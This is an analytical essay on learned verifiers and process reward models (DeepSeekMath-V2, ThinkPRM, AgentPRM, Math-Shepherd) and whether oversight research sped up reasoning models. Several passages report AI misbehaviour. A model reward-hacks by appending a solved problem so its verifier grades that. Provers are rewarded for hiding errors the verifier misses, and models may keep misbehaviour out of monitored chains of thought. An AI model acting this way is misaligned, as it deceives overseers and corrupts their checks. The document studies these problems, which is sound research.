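A product that runs several attempts at once may still not use a verifier, since a company might run them in parallel for speed and choose the answer by vote. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Faster and Better LLMs via Latency-Aware Test-Time Scaling*, tested a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model on MATH problems. One long chain of thought used fewer tokens than a vote among shorter ones, but the vote could reach the same accuracy 1.6 times faster because the attempts ran in parallel.

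### Checking inside the chain of thought

OpenAI may use simpler selection methods because reasoning models now do part of the checking themselves. In 2024, Snell and colleagues found that asking a model to correct its mathematics rarely worked, so they trained one to revise its answers. Its accuracy rose over successive attempts, but it turned about 38% of its correct answers into wrong ones, so they used a vote or a verifier to pick the best answer from each series. They expected later models to be better at checking and revising.

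OpenAI credited reinforcement learning with teaching o1 to correct its mistakes, and DeepSeek's results suggest that this kind of reasoning improves accuracy in a way that voting among separate answers can't. On problems from 2024 mathematics competitions, R1 solved 61.8% using an average of 8,793 thinking tokens, while GPT-4o solved 24.7% using an average of 711 tokens. Taking a vote among 16 GPT-4o answers used more tokens than R1 did but hardly improved GPT-4o's score. *DeepSeek-R1* attributes this to separate answers being unable to build on one another. However, the two systems also differ in their base models and training, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of self-checking.

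The five- to sevenfold rise in reflective words during R1-Zero's training is weaker evidence. The three experts who chose the words included "but" and "however", which are also common in text that involves no checking. If DeepSeek counted the words per output, the rise could come entirely from R1-Zero's outputs getting longer.

R1 does not catch all of its own mistakes. DeepSeek acknowledges that it can get trapped in a wrong line of reasoning, and a fresh attempt gives it another chance to avoid the mistake. Voting across attempts raised R1's AIME score by almost seven points, which would not have happened if R1 had caught every error it was able to correct.

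Moving the checks into the chain of thought also changes what people can supervise. OpenAI said it would not train "any policy compliance or user preferences onto the chain of thought" because it might want to monitor o1's reasoning for signs that the model was manipulating users. Lightman and colleagues had hoped to reward reasoning that people endorse, whereas OpenAI now saw a safety benefit in leaving some aspects of the reasoning untrained. Its statement doesn't rule out rewarding steps for being mathematically correct.

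A model that checks its own reasoning may miss the kinds of mistakes it tends to make, as Kimi K2 may when it grades its own answers. o3's brute-force tests reduce this problem because they run two programs and compare the outputs. But o3 wrote both programs, so if it misread the question, both could give the same wrong answer.

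## Why did learned verifiers return for proofs and agents?

A proof question already states its conclusion, so a program has no final answer to compare with a known one. DeepSeek left proofs out of R1's training because their correctness is hard to determine, and a formal proof checker can only help once someone has translated the problem into its language. Agents are models that carry out a task through a series of actions, such as opening web pages or running commands. A task may last for hours and end in a single success or failure, or in a result whose quality is disputable. An outcome reward then gives one late and perhaps unreliable signal for hundreds of actions.

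In November 2025, ten months after R1, DeepSeek published a model trained to write proofs using rewards from a learned verifier. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) report that models trained on final answers still often write invalid proofs and approve many wrong ones, including some with obvious flaws. Feng and colleagues had found R1 better at spotting errors than trained process reward models (PRMs), but on school and competition problems, not on proofs.

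### Training a model to mark proofs

DeepSeek built its verifier in four steps:

1. The team collected 17,503 problems that call for a proof from Art of Problem Solving, a website for competition mathematics.
2. One of DeepSeek's existing reasoning models wrote proofs and revised them over several rounds.
3. Mathematicians marked a random sample of the proofs. A complete and rigorous proof got 1, a sound proof with minor errors or missing details got 0.5, and a proof with a fatal error or gap got 0.
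4. A language model learned through reinforcement learning to write an analysis of each proof and then give it a mark.

The reward for the verifier was

R = R_format × (1 − |s′ − s|),

where s′ is the verifier's mark, s is the expert's mark, and R_format is 1 if the analysis follows the required layout and 0 otherwise. A verifier that gives 0.5 to a proof the expert marked 0 therefore earns 0.5. This is close to the way DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, with the expert's mark as the known answer. The proofs had no answer key, so DeepSeek paid experts to create one for the task of marking them.

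The verifier discusses individual steps in its analysis but gives one mark to the whole proof, so it isn't a process reward model (PRM). DeepSeek therefore did not have to define a step, and the difficulty of doing so was its first objection to PRMs in the R1 report.

Rewarding only the mark has a familiar weakness. A verifier can correctly give a bad proof 0 and justify the mark with an error that isn't there, just as a model can reach the right answer through false reasoning. DeepSeek therefore trained a second model, the meta-verifier, to judge whether the errors listed in an analysis exist and whether they justify the mark. Experts again supplied the training scores, this time for the quality of analyses. The verifier's reward then became

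R = R_format × R_score × R_meta,

where R_score is the term 1 − |s′ − s| from before and R_meta is the meta-verifier's score. Because the terms multiply, a correct mark with invented reasons earns nothing if the meta-verifier gives the analysis 0.

The meta-verifier's average score for the analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the marks stayed as accurate as before. This is weak evidence that the analyses became more honest, because training had rewarded the verifier for raising this same score. The score would also have risen if the verifier had learned to exploit the meta-verifier's errors.

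### Rewarding the prover for admitting mistakes

DeepSeek then trained a proof-writing model, the prover, using the verifier's scores. The prover could improve a proof when the verifier pointed out errors. But when the team asked it to write and assess a proof in one response, it tended to call its proof correct even when the verifier easily found flaws.

The team changed the reward so that the prover also had to mark its own proof. The verifier gives the proof a mark s, and the prover claims a mark s′ in a written self-analysis. If the layout is right, the reward is

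R = 0.76 s + 0.24 × (1 − |s′ − s|) × R_meta,

where R_meta is now the quality score for the self-analysis. The table gives the highest reward available in each case, assuming that the self-analysis gets full marks for quality.

| Verifier's mark | Mark the prover claims | Highest reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.88 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.00 |

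The prover gets a higher reward for admitting a failure than for hiding it, and a higher reward still for a better proof. It therefore does best if it looks for errors and fixes them before it submits. The instructions also include a warning: "If you cheat, we will know, and you will be penalized!"

The second row shows the limit of this scheme. Suppose the prover finds a real error the verifier missed. If it reports the error and claims a score of 0.5, it earns at most 0.88, but if it omits the error and claims 1, it can earn the full reward. Training therefore rewards honesty only about errors the verifier can find, while scalable oversight is mainly concerned with errors the supervisor misses.

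### Marking harder proofs without people

As the prover improved, its errors became harder to find, and DeepSeek had to keep training the verifier on new proofs. At first, experts marked these proofs with the help of several analyses that the verifier had written. The team noticed that checking a reported error was easier than finding one, for models as well as for people, and automated the work as follows:

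1. The verifier writes many independent analyses of a proof.
2. For each analysis that reports an error, the model runs several meta-verifications, and the analysis counts as valid if most of them confirm it.
3. If enough valid analyses agree on the lowest mark, the proof gets that mark. If no reported error survives, it gets 1. In unclear cases, the team discards the proof or sends it to an expert.

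This procedure replaced human marking entirely in the last two rounds of training. Shao and colleagues report that its marks agreed well with experts' judgement, but give no rate of agreement.

Repeated checks help most when each one has some chance of finding the error. If a single analysis finds a flaw 10% of the time, 64 independent analyses will all miss it only about 0.1% of the time. If the verifier can never detect that kind of flaw, more analyses won't help, and the proof will enter the training data with full marks. DeepSeek also started each new prover from the latest verifier, so the two models may well have missed some of the same flaws.

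### The contest results

For the hardest problems, DeepSeek used a search in which the final model both wrote and checked proofs. The search began with 64 proofs and 64 analyses of each. In every round, the 64 highest-scoring proofs were each paired with eight of their analyses, and the model wrote a revised proof for every pair. The search stopped when a proof passed all 64 checks or after 16 rounds. Mathematicians then graded the best proof.

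| Contest | Result | Share of points (%) |
|---|---|---|
| International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) 2025 | 5 of 6 problems solved | 83.3 |
| China Mathematical Olympiad 2024 | 4 of 6 solved, partial credit on another | 73.8 |
| Putnam 2024 (undergraduates) | 11 of 12 solved, minor errors in the last | 98.3 |

The first two results are at gold-medal level. The Putnam score was 118 out of 120, and the best human contestant scored 90. All three contests took place before DeepSeek published the model, so its training data might have included some of the solutions.

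The expert marking is the most important part of this evidence. A model that had only learned to get proofs past its verifier would have produced proofs that passed all 64 automatic checks but failed the expert marking. For every problem the experts counted as fully solved, the proof had passed all 64 checks. On most of the others, the model had correctly identified what was wrong with its own proof.

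DeepSeek's comparison with rival models is less convincing. On 91 in-house problems, DeepSeekMath-V2 beat GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in all five branches of mathematics tested, but DeepSeek's own verifier graded the answers, and only DeepSeekMath-V2 had trained against that verifier.

### What OpenAI disclosed about its olympiad model

OpenAI had announced a gold-medal score on the same IMO problems in July 2025. Alexander Wei, who led the announcement, wrote that olympiad proofs are hard to verify and that progress on them had required going beyond clear-cut, checkable rewards. He credited general advances in reinforcement learning and in using computing power when the model answers, rather than a method designed for olympiads.

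Wei did not explain what replaced the checkable reward. Press reports of a "universal verifier" suggest it was a learned verifier like DeepSeek's, but his description would also fit a judge that compares proofs with known solutions. OpenAI has not published the details, so DeepSeek's account is much better evidence that a learned verifier can train a model to write proofs.

Google DeepMind's Deep Think model also reached gold level in 2025, writing its proofs in ordinary language. Shao and colleagues call this an "existence proof" that language models can verify complex proofs. That claim goes well beyond the result, because the model could have learned to write correct proofs without learning from a model that can check them.

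### Verifiers that reason before they judge

DeepSeek's verifier is a generative verifier, which means it writes an analysis before giving a verdict. Most PRMs from 2022 and 2023 were classifiers that read a step and returned a number. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025) describes generative PRMs as first writing a critique of the step, then scoring the step based on that critique. One of its examples, GenPRM, uses extra computation on each judgement to make its scores more stable.

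Khalifa, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Process Reward Models That Think*, built such a verifier, ThinkPRM, from existing reasoning models. They first tried asking reasoning models to check each step of a solution. Changing a few words of the request could move the score by three or four points. Some models solved the problem themselves instead of checking the solution, and others repeated themselves until they reached their output limit.

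To collect examples of good checking, the researchers then had the reasoning model QwQ-32B-Preview check solutions from OpenAI's PRM800K dataset. They kept an analysis only if its verdict on every step matched the human label. One thousand analyses, covering about 8,000 step labels, were enough to train the models. Training the largest one took about four and a half hours on a single chip.

For comparison, the team trained ordinary classifiers from the same base models on all 712,000 usable labels. ThinkPRM beat them by up to eight points on ProcessBench using about 1% of the labels. It also did better at choosing answers in physics and programming, although it was trained only on mathematics.

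The verifiers needed fewer labels because their base models had already learned to reason at length. Three of the four base models were Qwen models distilled from R1. By April 2025, researchers were clearly building better verifiers from reasoning models, whether or not verifier research had helped to produce such models.

An analysis can reach the right verdict for a bad reason, so selecting analyses by their verdicts doesn't solve the problem that DeepSeek's meta-verifier addresses. Khalifa and colleagues acknowledge that some such analyses may remain in their data. They used ThinkPRM to choose answers and guide searches, so their main results don't show whether it would remain reliable as a reward in training.

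### Step labels without an answer key

ThinkPRM relied on human labels, and earlier automatic methods mostly relied on known answers. *ScalePRM* tries to avoid both. A model with 14 billion parameters wrote eight solutions to each of 8,000 mathematics problems, and a 32-billion-parameter model checked every solution 16 times. A majority vote among the 16 checks decided whether each step was correct. The researchers then kept one written check that agreed with the vote on every step and used it to train the verifier.

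They trained two versions, one that gives only verdicts and one that also writes its reasons. The table shows their ProcessBench scores with different training labels.

| Source of the labels | Verdicts only (F1) | With written reasons (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| One check | 63.9 | 59.8 |
| One check by a model that knows the answer | 66.4 | 63.2 |
| Vote on each step among 16 checks | 67.5 | 65.7 |

Voting did slightly better than giving the checker the known answer. The researchers think the answer misled the checker, which tended to approve bad steps when the final answer was right and reject good steps when the final answer was wrong. They also labelled 788 steps without seeing the automatic labels. The vote matched their labels on 89% of the steps, compared with 76% for a single check.

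The team then used the verifiers as the reward for training Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Averaged over six mathematics tests, the model scored 34.5% before reinforcement learning, 43.9% after training with an answer key, 44.1% with the verdict-only verifier and 47.4% with the verifier that writes reasons. On the 2024 and 2025 AIME, the model trained with the last verifier beat the one trained with the answer key by a single question each year. Qwen2.5-Math-7B had improved on random rewards in the *Spurious Rewards* experiments, but it did not improve here when a coin toss decided the reward, so that effect probably doesn't explain the gain.

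The verifier that explains its verdicts was worse at finding errors than the verdict-only version, but it worked better as a reward. The researchers credit the richer feedback in its explanations. However, the model in training received only the final yes or no, so the explanations could only have helped by making that verdict more reliable. A score on a test like ProcessBench is a poor guide to which verifier will train a model best.

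The method also relied on outside help, even though it did not use answers. The checking model was more than twice the size of the one that wrote the solutions, and some of its ability presumably passed into the verifier. With a 14-billion-parameter checker, the verdict-only score fell from 67.5 to 65.1, though voting still beat a single check. The researchers tested the method only on mathematics, where known answers let them measure whether it worked. Lightman and colleagues had also tested only on mathematics in 2023, and neither study shows how well its method would work where nobody has the answer.

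### Actions that are neither right nor wrong

A step in a mathematical solution is usually either valid or not, but an agent's action often can't be judged that way. An agent that opens the wrong web page can go back. An agent may also have to leave the right page to log in before it can post a comment, even though leaving looks like a detour.

Xi, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *AgentPRM*, treat each action as a step and score it by what it does to the agent's chances. They call the probability of finishing the task after an action its "promise", written Q(s_t, a_t), where s_t is the situation and a_t is the action. "Progress" is the change from the previous action:

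A_t = Q(s_t, a_t) − Q(s_{t−1}, a_{t−1}).

Suppose a shopping agent has a 40% chance of buying the right coat. It opens the wrong product page, and its chance falls only to 35% because it can still go back. It then goes back and finds the right coat, which raises its chance to 70%. A progress score measures the change in the chance of success, so opening the wrong page scores −0.05 and the later action scores +0.35. An outcome reward would give both actions the same credit if the agent bought the coat.

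Nobody can observe these probabilities directly, so the Math-Shepherd approach estimates them by restarting the task from the point after each action and counting how often the agent succeeds. Xi and colleagues compared this approach, using 16 restarts per action, with their own method, which works backwards from the final result of each attempt and uses the verifier's current predictions to fill in the intermediate values. The Math-Shepherd approach used 1.5 to 2.8 times as many tokens as their method and produced worse verifiers.

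They tested the verifier on a simulated online shop (WebShop), a grid world with doors and keys (BabyAI) and a crafting game based on Minecraft (TextCraft). These are the results for a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters. In the last three rows, a verifier guided a beam search that kept eight partial attempts and tried eight next actions for each.

| Method | WebShop (%) | BabyAI (reward × 100) | TextCraft (%) |
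|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating expert attempts, no search | 46.0 | 67.4 | 29.8 |
| Outcome reward model | 57.0 | 83.7 | 43.3 |
| Promise only | 54.5 | 89.1 | 44.3 |
| Promise and progress | 76.0 | 89.8 | 56.7 |

Scoring progress helped a lot in the shop and the crafting game but hardly at all in the grid world. Xi and colleagues also used the verifier as a reward for reinforcement learning on two of the tasks, where performance improved more steadily than with the other learned verifiers.

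These tasks are short. The researchers capped the shop at six rounds of interaction and the two games at 20, so the results are weak evidence about work that lasts for hours. Each environment also scores the agent at the end, and the verifier learns from that score. AgentPRM helps when the result comes late, because it divides the credit among the actions, but it doesn't help when the result is ambiguous, since a wrong score at the end would corrupt the estimate for every earlier action.

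### Objections to the return

Reward hacking remains a danger with the newer methods. In one *ScalePRM* run, the model learned to append an unrelated problem that it had already solved. The verifier graded that problem instead of the real one and gave full marks, while the model's accuracy on tests fell almost to zero. The researchers had to discover this trick before they could stop it with a rule allowing only one boxed answer and nothing after it. Another run used no verifier and rewarded agreement among the model's own answers. This worked for about 150 steps, until the model learned to give the same wrong answer every time.

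Bhat proposes checking steps with a program, which leaves less for a model to exploit. But no program can directly check a proof written in ordinary language.

Learned verification also takes far more computation. If the olympiad search gives every revised proof 64 analyses, as it does the first ones, each round requires 512 × 64 = 32,768 analyses, and a full search on one problem takes roughly half a million. Checking an R1-Zero answer took one quick comparison. DeepSeek had rejected PRMs for R1 partly because of the extra computation and complexity, but it accepted both for proofs, retraining the verifier in every training round and adding a model to check it. Its earlier judgement against PRMs still makes sense for problems with a known answer, where the extra work would have helped little.

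A separate safety objection is that a model rewarded for how its reasoning looks might learn to keep signs of misbehaviour out of its chain of thought, where developers look for them. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways* reports that OpenAI's guidelines of September 2026 therefore recommend that automated graders not see a model's step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* presents the guidelines as a reflection of what the company had learned so far.

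This rules out a PRM that scores the private reasoning of a model like R1, but it still allows DeepSeek's method. DeepSeekMath-V2's verifier reads the finished proof and the self-analysis that follows it, both of which the model writes for a reader.

### What the new verifiers took from oversight research

ThinkPRM draws most directly on oversight research. Khalifa and colleagues cite Uesato and colleagues and Lightman and colleagues, and they took both their solutions and their human labels from PRM800K. They add that automatic labels could replace the human ones, so the dataset was convenient for their method but perhaps not essential.

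Xi and colleagues name the same two papers among the process supervision work that inspired them. Their method of estimating promise and progress comes from older reinforcement learning research, which had no particular connection with oversight.

*ScalePRM* also cites both papers, along with two OpenAI studies of models that write critiques, by Saunders and colleagues in 2022 and McAleese and colleagues in 2024. Its researchers drew on the critique studies for one of their labelling methods, in which a model criticises its own check and then revises it, but voting on each step worked better.

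DeepSeekMath-V2 is the most impressive of the four, but its link to oversight research is the hardest to establish. It cites none of the work by Cobbe, Uesato, Lightman, Saunders or McAleese and their colleagues. Yet DeepSeek's experts marked proofs with the verifier's analyses beside them, as OpenAI's critique research had proposed. Zhihong Shao and colleagues present this as something they learned while labelling proofs. They may have arrived at it independently, since anyone with too many proofs to mark and a model that can find errors might try it. But Shao had worked on Math-Shepherd, so he knew the literature on checking steps well.

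## Did early verifier work persuade laboratories to invest in reasoning models?

Several researchers worked on verifiers before they worked on reasoning models, as Zhihong Shao did at DeepSeek. A company can leave a method out of its final training and still benefit from the research on it, in at least four ways:

- People: researchers learn their skills on verifiers and take them to the next project.
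- Data and tools: labels, test sets and algorithms outlast the project that produced them.
- Evidence about computing power: verifier results show that spending more computation on each answer pays off, and managers fund more of it.
- Warnings: a method fails or costs too much, so the next team avoids it.

Evidence about computing power is the most directly relevant to why a laboratory would invest in reasoning. It is also the hardest to trace, because companies publish author lists but not budget discussions.

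### From the verifier papers to o1

OpenAI's list of contributors to o1 names 21 people as foundational to the reasoning research. Four of them, Hunter Lightman, Vineet Kosaraju, Ilya Sutskever and Karl Cobbe, co-wrote *Let's Verify Step by Step* with six others. One of the six, Bowen Baker, has a smaller role on the list. The other five, including the alignment researcher Jan Leike, are not on it.

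The 2021 verifier paper has closer ties to o1's leaders. Jerry Tworek, who led the o1 research overall, was one of its authors, as were Mark Chen and Lukasz Kaiser, who also had leadership roles. The paper's aim was to raise scores, so o1's leaders are connected to verifier research mainly through work done mostly for reasons other than oversight.

Some contributors to o1 had worked on research with a clearer safety purpose. Nat McAleese, who had trained models to write critiques for code reviewers, was a core contributor. Jonathan Uesato, who had led DeepMind's 2022 study of process feedback, helped test o1 for dangerous capabilities.

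These overlaps show that people carried experience from one project to the next, but they are weak evidence of persuasion. OpenAI would probably have put its mathematics specialists on a reasoning project even if their earlier results had not influenced the decision to start it.

### The MathGen team

By July 2023, Lightman had been at OpenAI for about a year and a half and was working on the MathGen team. In the talk that OpenAI posted that month, he said he had learned from the 2021 verifiers that language models were bad at solving mathematics problems but could learn to tell right solutions from wrong ones. He took this as a sign that the models had more mathematical ability than their answers showed, and that researchers might be able to draw it out.

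This is good evidence that a verifier result encouraged one team to keep working on reasoning, but we can infer little from it about how much OpenAI decided to spend. Lightman also gave a reason, independent of verifiers, for letting models write more. A model that shows its work can use more computation than one that has to answer at once.

Lightman's team had also learned how expensive step labels were, and he said they "only got one go" at the full process with GPT-4. He was therefore looking for ways to use model-generated data instead. A large model could already label data for a small one, but improving a large model with its own output was harder, and he thought nobody had conclusive results on that yet.

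R1-Zero later did this for problems with known answers by learning from its own attempts. OpenAI may have reached a similar solution for o1 partly because human labels had been so expensive, but its researchers have not publicly described such a decision.

MathGen continued after o1. Alexander Wei, a core contributor to o1, told Scientific American that he was on the MathGen team when he began preparing OpenAI's model for the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. In Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI’s IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math*, he said the ideas had started to come together about six months earlier and the final push had taken only a couple of months. He also said the project built on the work of many others at OpenAI.

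### What convinced the o1 researchers

After o1's release, the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital interviewed three of the model's developers in *Noam Brown, Ilge Akkaya & Hunter Lightman of OpenAI's o1 Research Team*. The hosts asked whether the three had always believed that the approach would work. Lightman said he had started with less conviction than Brown. He had spent most of his time at OpenAI trying to make models better at mathematics, and his colleagues had built several "bespoke systems" for this.

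He changed his mind when a model trained with the new method scored higher on mathematics tests than any of those systems. He also read its reasoning, in which the model identified a mistake, went back and looked for another approach. He had long hoped to see a language model do this but had doubted that one trained to predict the next token ever would.

The 2023 process reward model (PRM) was probably part of one of the bespoke systems. If so, it provided a baseline score, and Lightman was convinced when he saw the new method beat it. He didn't say how the new method worked, so that method may still have used a learned verifier to provide the reward.

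Brown's early research, by contrast, was on poker, where programs play much better if they have time to think. He noted that AlphaGo took about 30 seconds over a move and was noticeably worse than top human players when it had to move instantly. ChatGPT answered almost at once, and he joined OpenAI wanting to give language models time to think too.

Brown and his colleagues discussed how to make a model recognise its mistakes and try other approaches. As a baseline, they had it think for longer, and it began to do both largely on its own. In Lightman's account, Brown, a games researcher, persuaded him, a verifier researcher. Lightman recalled that Brown kept asking why they didn't let the model think for longer, and that it improved when they did.

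Brown's reasoning does rely, like verifier research, on what he called the gap between generating and verifying. A Sudoku is hard to solve but easy to check, so extra time to try possibilities is useful. Someone who doesn't know the capital of Bhutan gains nothing from thinking longer, because they can't recognise the right answer. Cobbe and colleagues used the same gap when they trained a model to choose among 100 solutions. But computer scientists had already studied this gap for decades, so Brown didn't need the verifier papers to think of it.

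Brown also said that OpenAI's leaders believed something in this direction "had to work" and kept investing after early setbacks. He didn't say why they believed this.

In Mint's *You were once smarter than AI at math. Yes, even you*, Chen, now OpenAI's chief research officer, remembers "jumping up and down" at the 2021 verifier system's score on school mathematics problems. He later helped to lead o1, so his excitement makes it more plausible that early verifier work persuaded OpenAI to invest in reasoning models. But he was recalling it five years later and did not connect it with a decision to fund anything.

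### How Math-Shepherd labelled steps

At DeepSeek, the link runs through a PRM that needed no human step labels. Shao, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, judged a step by whether it could still lead to the right answer. Their method works as follows:

1. A model writes a solution to a problem with a known answer.
2. A second model, the completer, starts from the end of a given step and finishes the solution several times.
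3. A program compares the final answers with the known one.
4. A soft label records the share of continuations that were right. A hard label is 1 if at least one was right and 0 otherwise.

Suppose a shop has five boxes of 12 eggs and eight eggs break in total, which leaves 52. A model misreads the question, and the completer continues from each step eight times, with these invented results:

| Step | Right continuations | Soft label | Hard label |
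|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 12 = 60 eggs | 7 of 8 | 0.875 | 1 |
| Eight break in each box, so 40 break | 1 of 8 | 0.125 | 1 |
| 60 − 40 = 20 eggs are left | 0 of 8 | 0 | 0 |

The hard label accepts the second step because one continuation recovered from the mistake. More continuations make such a recovery more likely. When the researchers marked 160 steps by hand, hard labels from four continuations were 86% accurate, and accuracy fell as they added more continuations. They still trained on hard labels, which were simpler to use and produced verifiers about as good as those trained on soft labels.

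The method labelled about 440,000 solutions without paid human readers, but it also removed the human judgement that oversight researchers had valued. The algebra solution with the false rule about fractions would probably pass, because continuations from its false first step would usually still reach 5.

### A PRM that worked in training

Shao and colleagues used Math-Shepherd both to choose among answers and to train models. The table shows single-answer scores for Mistral-7B, a small open model:

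| Training | GSM8K (%) | MATH (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Before further training | 77.9 | 28.6 |
| Imitating its own correct solutions | 79.0 | 29.9 |
| Reinforcement learning with an outcome reward model | 81.8 | 31.3 |
| Reinforcement learning with Math-Shepherd | 84.1 | 33.0 |

By December 2023, DeepSeek had encouraging evidence for reinforcement learning on mathematics, and the best result came from a PRM. The experiment did not test reinforcement learning with a plain answer checker, which R1-Zero later used. The closest comparison is imitation, where a program selected the correct solutions but the model never learned from its failures.

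In the same experiment, the Math-Shepherd verifier lost its advantage over majority voting after the model was trained with reinforcement learning. Before that training, using the verifier to choose among 256 answers scored 37.3% on a set of 500 MATH problems, compared with 35.1% for a majority vote. Afterward, the verifier scored 41.1% and the vote scored 42.3%. The researchers suspected that the original verifier was no longer good enough to supervise the improved model, and they left repeated rounds of training for later work.

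Thirteen months later, DeepSeek gave the resources needed to retrain a PRM as one reason for not using one in R1. *DeepSeek-R1* does not connect that decision to the Math-Shepherd experiment. But some of the same people worked on both, so this is the best-supported case of a later team learning from verifier research what to avoid.

### What passed from Math-Shepherd to R1

At least four of Math-Shepherd's nine authors also appear on R1's author list: Peiyi Wang, Zhihong Shao, Damai Dai and Deli Chen. Two others, R. X. Xu and Y. Wu, are probably the Runxin Xu and Yu Wu named among R1's core contributors. Wang worked on Math-Shepherd as an intern at DeepSeek.

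*DeepSeek-R1* credits Wang and Daya Guo with creating R1-Zero and showing that rewarding outcomes leads a model to develop long chains of thought. Wang, who had helped build a PRM, thus also helped show that a model could learn to reason without one. Wang and Runxin Xu refined GRPO, and Shao helped lead the work on mathematics data and rewards.

OpenAI's step labels were less useful to DeepSeek. Math-Shepherd's automatic labels produced a better verifier for MATH than PRM800K did. Math-Shepherd attributed this to the same mismatch with GPT-4's solutions that Snell and colleagues later described, and noted that its dataset was four times as large. But it adopted the 500 test problems that Lightman and colleagues had set aside. This set, now known as MATH-500, became a standard test, which can help a laboratory measure progress whatever reward it uses. DeepSeek reported that R1 solved 97.3%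 of the problems.

GRPO also has a history with PRMs. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), which introduced the algorithm, describes one version that rewards the final result and another that rewards steps. Like VeriGate later, the step version adds up a PRM's scores from each step onwards, here after rescaling them relative to the group. For token t in solution i, the advantage is

A_(i,t) = Σ r̃_(i,j), summed over every step j that ends at or after token t,

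where r̃_(i,j) is the rescaled score of step j in solution i. If three steps have rescaled scores of +0.5, −1.0 and +0.2, tokens in the first step get −0.3, those in the second get −0.8 and those in the third get +0.2. The sound first step gets a negative value here because a bad step follows it.

*DeepSeekMath* tried the process-reward version because outcome rewards "may not be sufficient and efficient" for complex mathematics. DeepSeek therefore still thought PRMs might be necessary when it developed its main training algorithm, but R1-Zero used the algorithm with only outcome rewards and did well on complex mathematics.

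None of this shows why DeepSeek's managers funded R1. Math-Shepherd raised scores by several points, which may have encouraged them to continue with reinforcement learning on mathematics. OpenAI's release of o1, four months before R1, gave them a much stronger reason to invest.

### Did games and scaling supply the conviction?

A competing explanation is that laboratories would have invested in reasoning without any verifier research, because game-playing AI, earlier reinforcement learning and the success of larger models had already convinced them. Bob McGrew, OpenAI's former head of research, supports part of this. In Sequoia Capital's *The Breakthroughs Needed for AGI Have Already Been Made*, he says OpenAI began experimenting with extra computation at answering time around 2020, just after training GPT-3, and started seriously developing the idea of reasoning in 2021.

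McGrew explained the decision by pointing out that most people can multiply two five-digit numbers on paper but not instantly in their heads, and that GPT-3 had no equivalent of a scratch pad. He and his former colleague Giambattista Parascandolo both thought a model would have to learn for itself how to use one. This argument for reasoning models does not depend on any result about verifiers.

McGrew's dates put OpenAI's first experiments before its verifier paper of October 2021. But the system in that paper generated 100 solutions to each problem, so it was also an experiment in using more computation to produce an answer. It may have been part of the early work he remembers. If so, OpenAI's interest in reasoning led it to build verifiers, and their success may have strengthened that interest.

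McGrew called the plan "fairly obvious internally", but his former colleagues remember more doubt. Brown said that the path was never clear and that much of the research had failed. Ilge Akkaya, who had joined OpenAI to work on robotics, said the approach was not obvious to her for a long time. McGrew was speaking in 2025, after o3's release, when it was easy to see which of the company's early ideas had mattered.

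Earlier reinforcement learning can't explain the investment by itself either. Brown recalled that it was fashionable until about 2019, and that many researchers lost faith in it when GPT-3 succeeded without it. By then, AlphaGo's results had been public for years without leading to anything like o1. Its tree search also didn't transfer easily to other tasks. It didn't suit poker, and DeepSeek later failed to make a similar search work for R1. Games gave Brown a reason to expect that thinking time would help, but he and his colleagues still had to find a method for language.

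Verifier research had also borrowed from research on games. Shao and colleagues write that tree search inspired their way of labelling steps, and they cite the AlphaGo paper. Math-Shepherd judges a step by completing the solution from that point, much as a game program can judge a move by playing out the rest of the game. So even if Math-Shepherd helped persuade DeepSeek, research on games would deserve part of the credit.

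In OpenAI's case, the evidence supports the rival account better than the claim that verifier results persuaded the company to invest. Brown credits games, McGrew describes an ability that GPT-3 lacked, and Lightman points to the scores and behaviour of an early version of o1. Chen's recollection is the main public evidence that verifier results persuaded the company.

### What would count as evidence of persuasion

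Interviews given after a success are weaker evidence than records made when the laboratories decided what to fund. The table lists evidence that would be more convincing and how much of it is public.

| Evidence | What is public |
|---|---|
| A plan or budget request that cites verifier results | None known from OpenAI or DeepSeek |
| A manager who says a verifier result changed a funding decision | None known; Chen describes only his excitement |
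| Spending on reasoning that rises soon after a verifier result | McGrew's rough dates, without figures |
| Similar laboratories that did no verifier research and invested later | No clean comparison, since others could follow o1 |

Verifier research may still have had influence despite the lack of such evidence. The o1 developers were speaking publicly about a product whose training OpenAI kept secret, and the hosts acknowledged that the developers could say only so much about how it worked. If OpenAI still used learned verifiers, its staff had a commercial reason not to mention them.

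Early verifier results may also have influenced DeepSeek's investment indirectly, even though R1-Zero's training used no learned verifier. They could have helped to persuade OpenAI to build o1, which could then have persuaded DeepSeek to build R1. The answer therefore depends mostly on what OpenAI's managers were thinking between 2021 and 2024, and the company has published very little about that.

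## Does this evidence weaken the charge that oversight research sped up capabilities?

The acceleration charge rests on four premises, and it fails if any of them is false:

1. Researchers developed learned verifiers in order to keep AI under human oversight.
2. Laboratories used that research, directly or indirectly, to build reasoning models.
3. Without the research, reasoning models would have arrived later.
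4. The harm from their earlier arrival outweighs what the research did for safety.

R1 is most informative about use. It also helps with timing, though less than it seems to at first.

Critics have argued the wider complaint against alignment research in more detail than the charge about verifiers. The longest recent version is *What just happened?* (2026), an essay by a former researcher at DeepMind and OpenAI. Its main examples are RLHF and the scaling of language models. It covers reasoning models only in a hypothetical, in which researchers might easily have invented such models if they had tried to automate alignment research a few years earlier.

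### Did researchers build verifiers for oversight?

OpenAI built its 2021 verifiers to raise scores, and later work, including Ought's *Supervise Process, not Outcomes*, had mixed motives. The charge assumes that this research was done for oversight, and a defender can reject that premise for much of it.

*What just happened?* objects to the mixture itself, arguing that researchers used safety to justify work a company would have wanted anyway. One of its examples is WebGPT, a 2021 OpenAI project that let a language model browse the web. The author remembers John Schulman presenting it as alignment work, roughly because models that can look things up will be more honest. That persuaded several safety-minded researchers to join, and much of its code was later used in ChatGPT.

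According to the essay, OpenAI's RLHF papers differ little from what "a prescient capabilities-maximizer" would have produced. If the same is true of verifiers, somebody who cared only about performance would have built them at about the same time. The oversight motive would then have sped up their development only if it brought in people or money that the work would otherwise have lacked.

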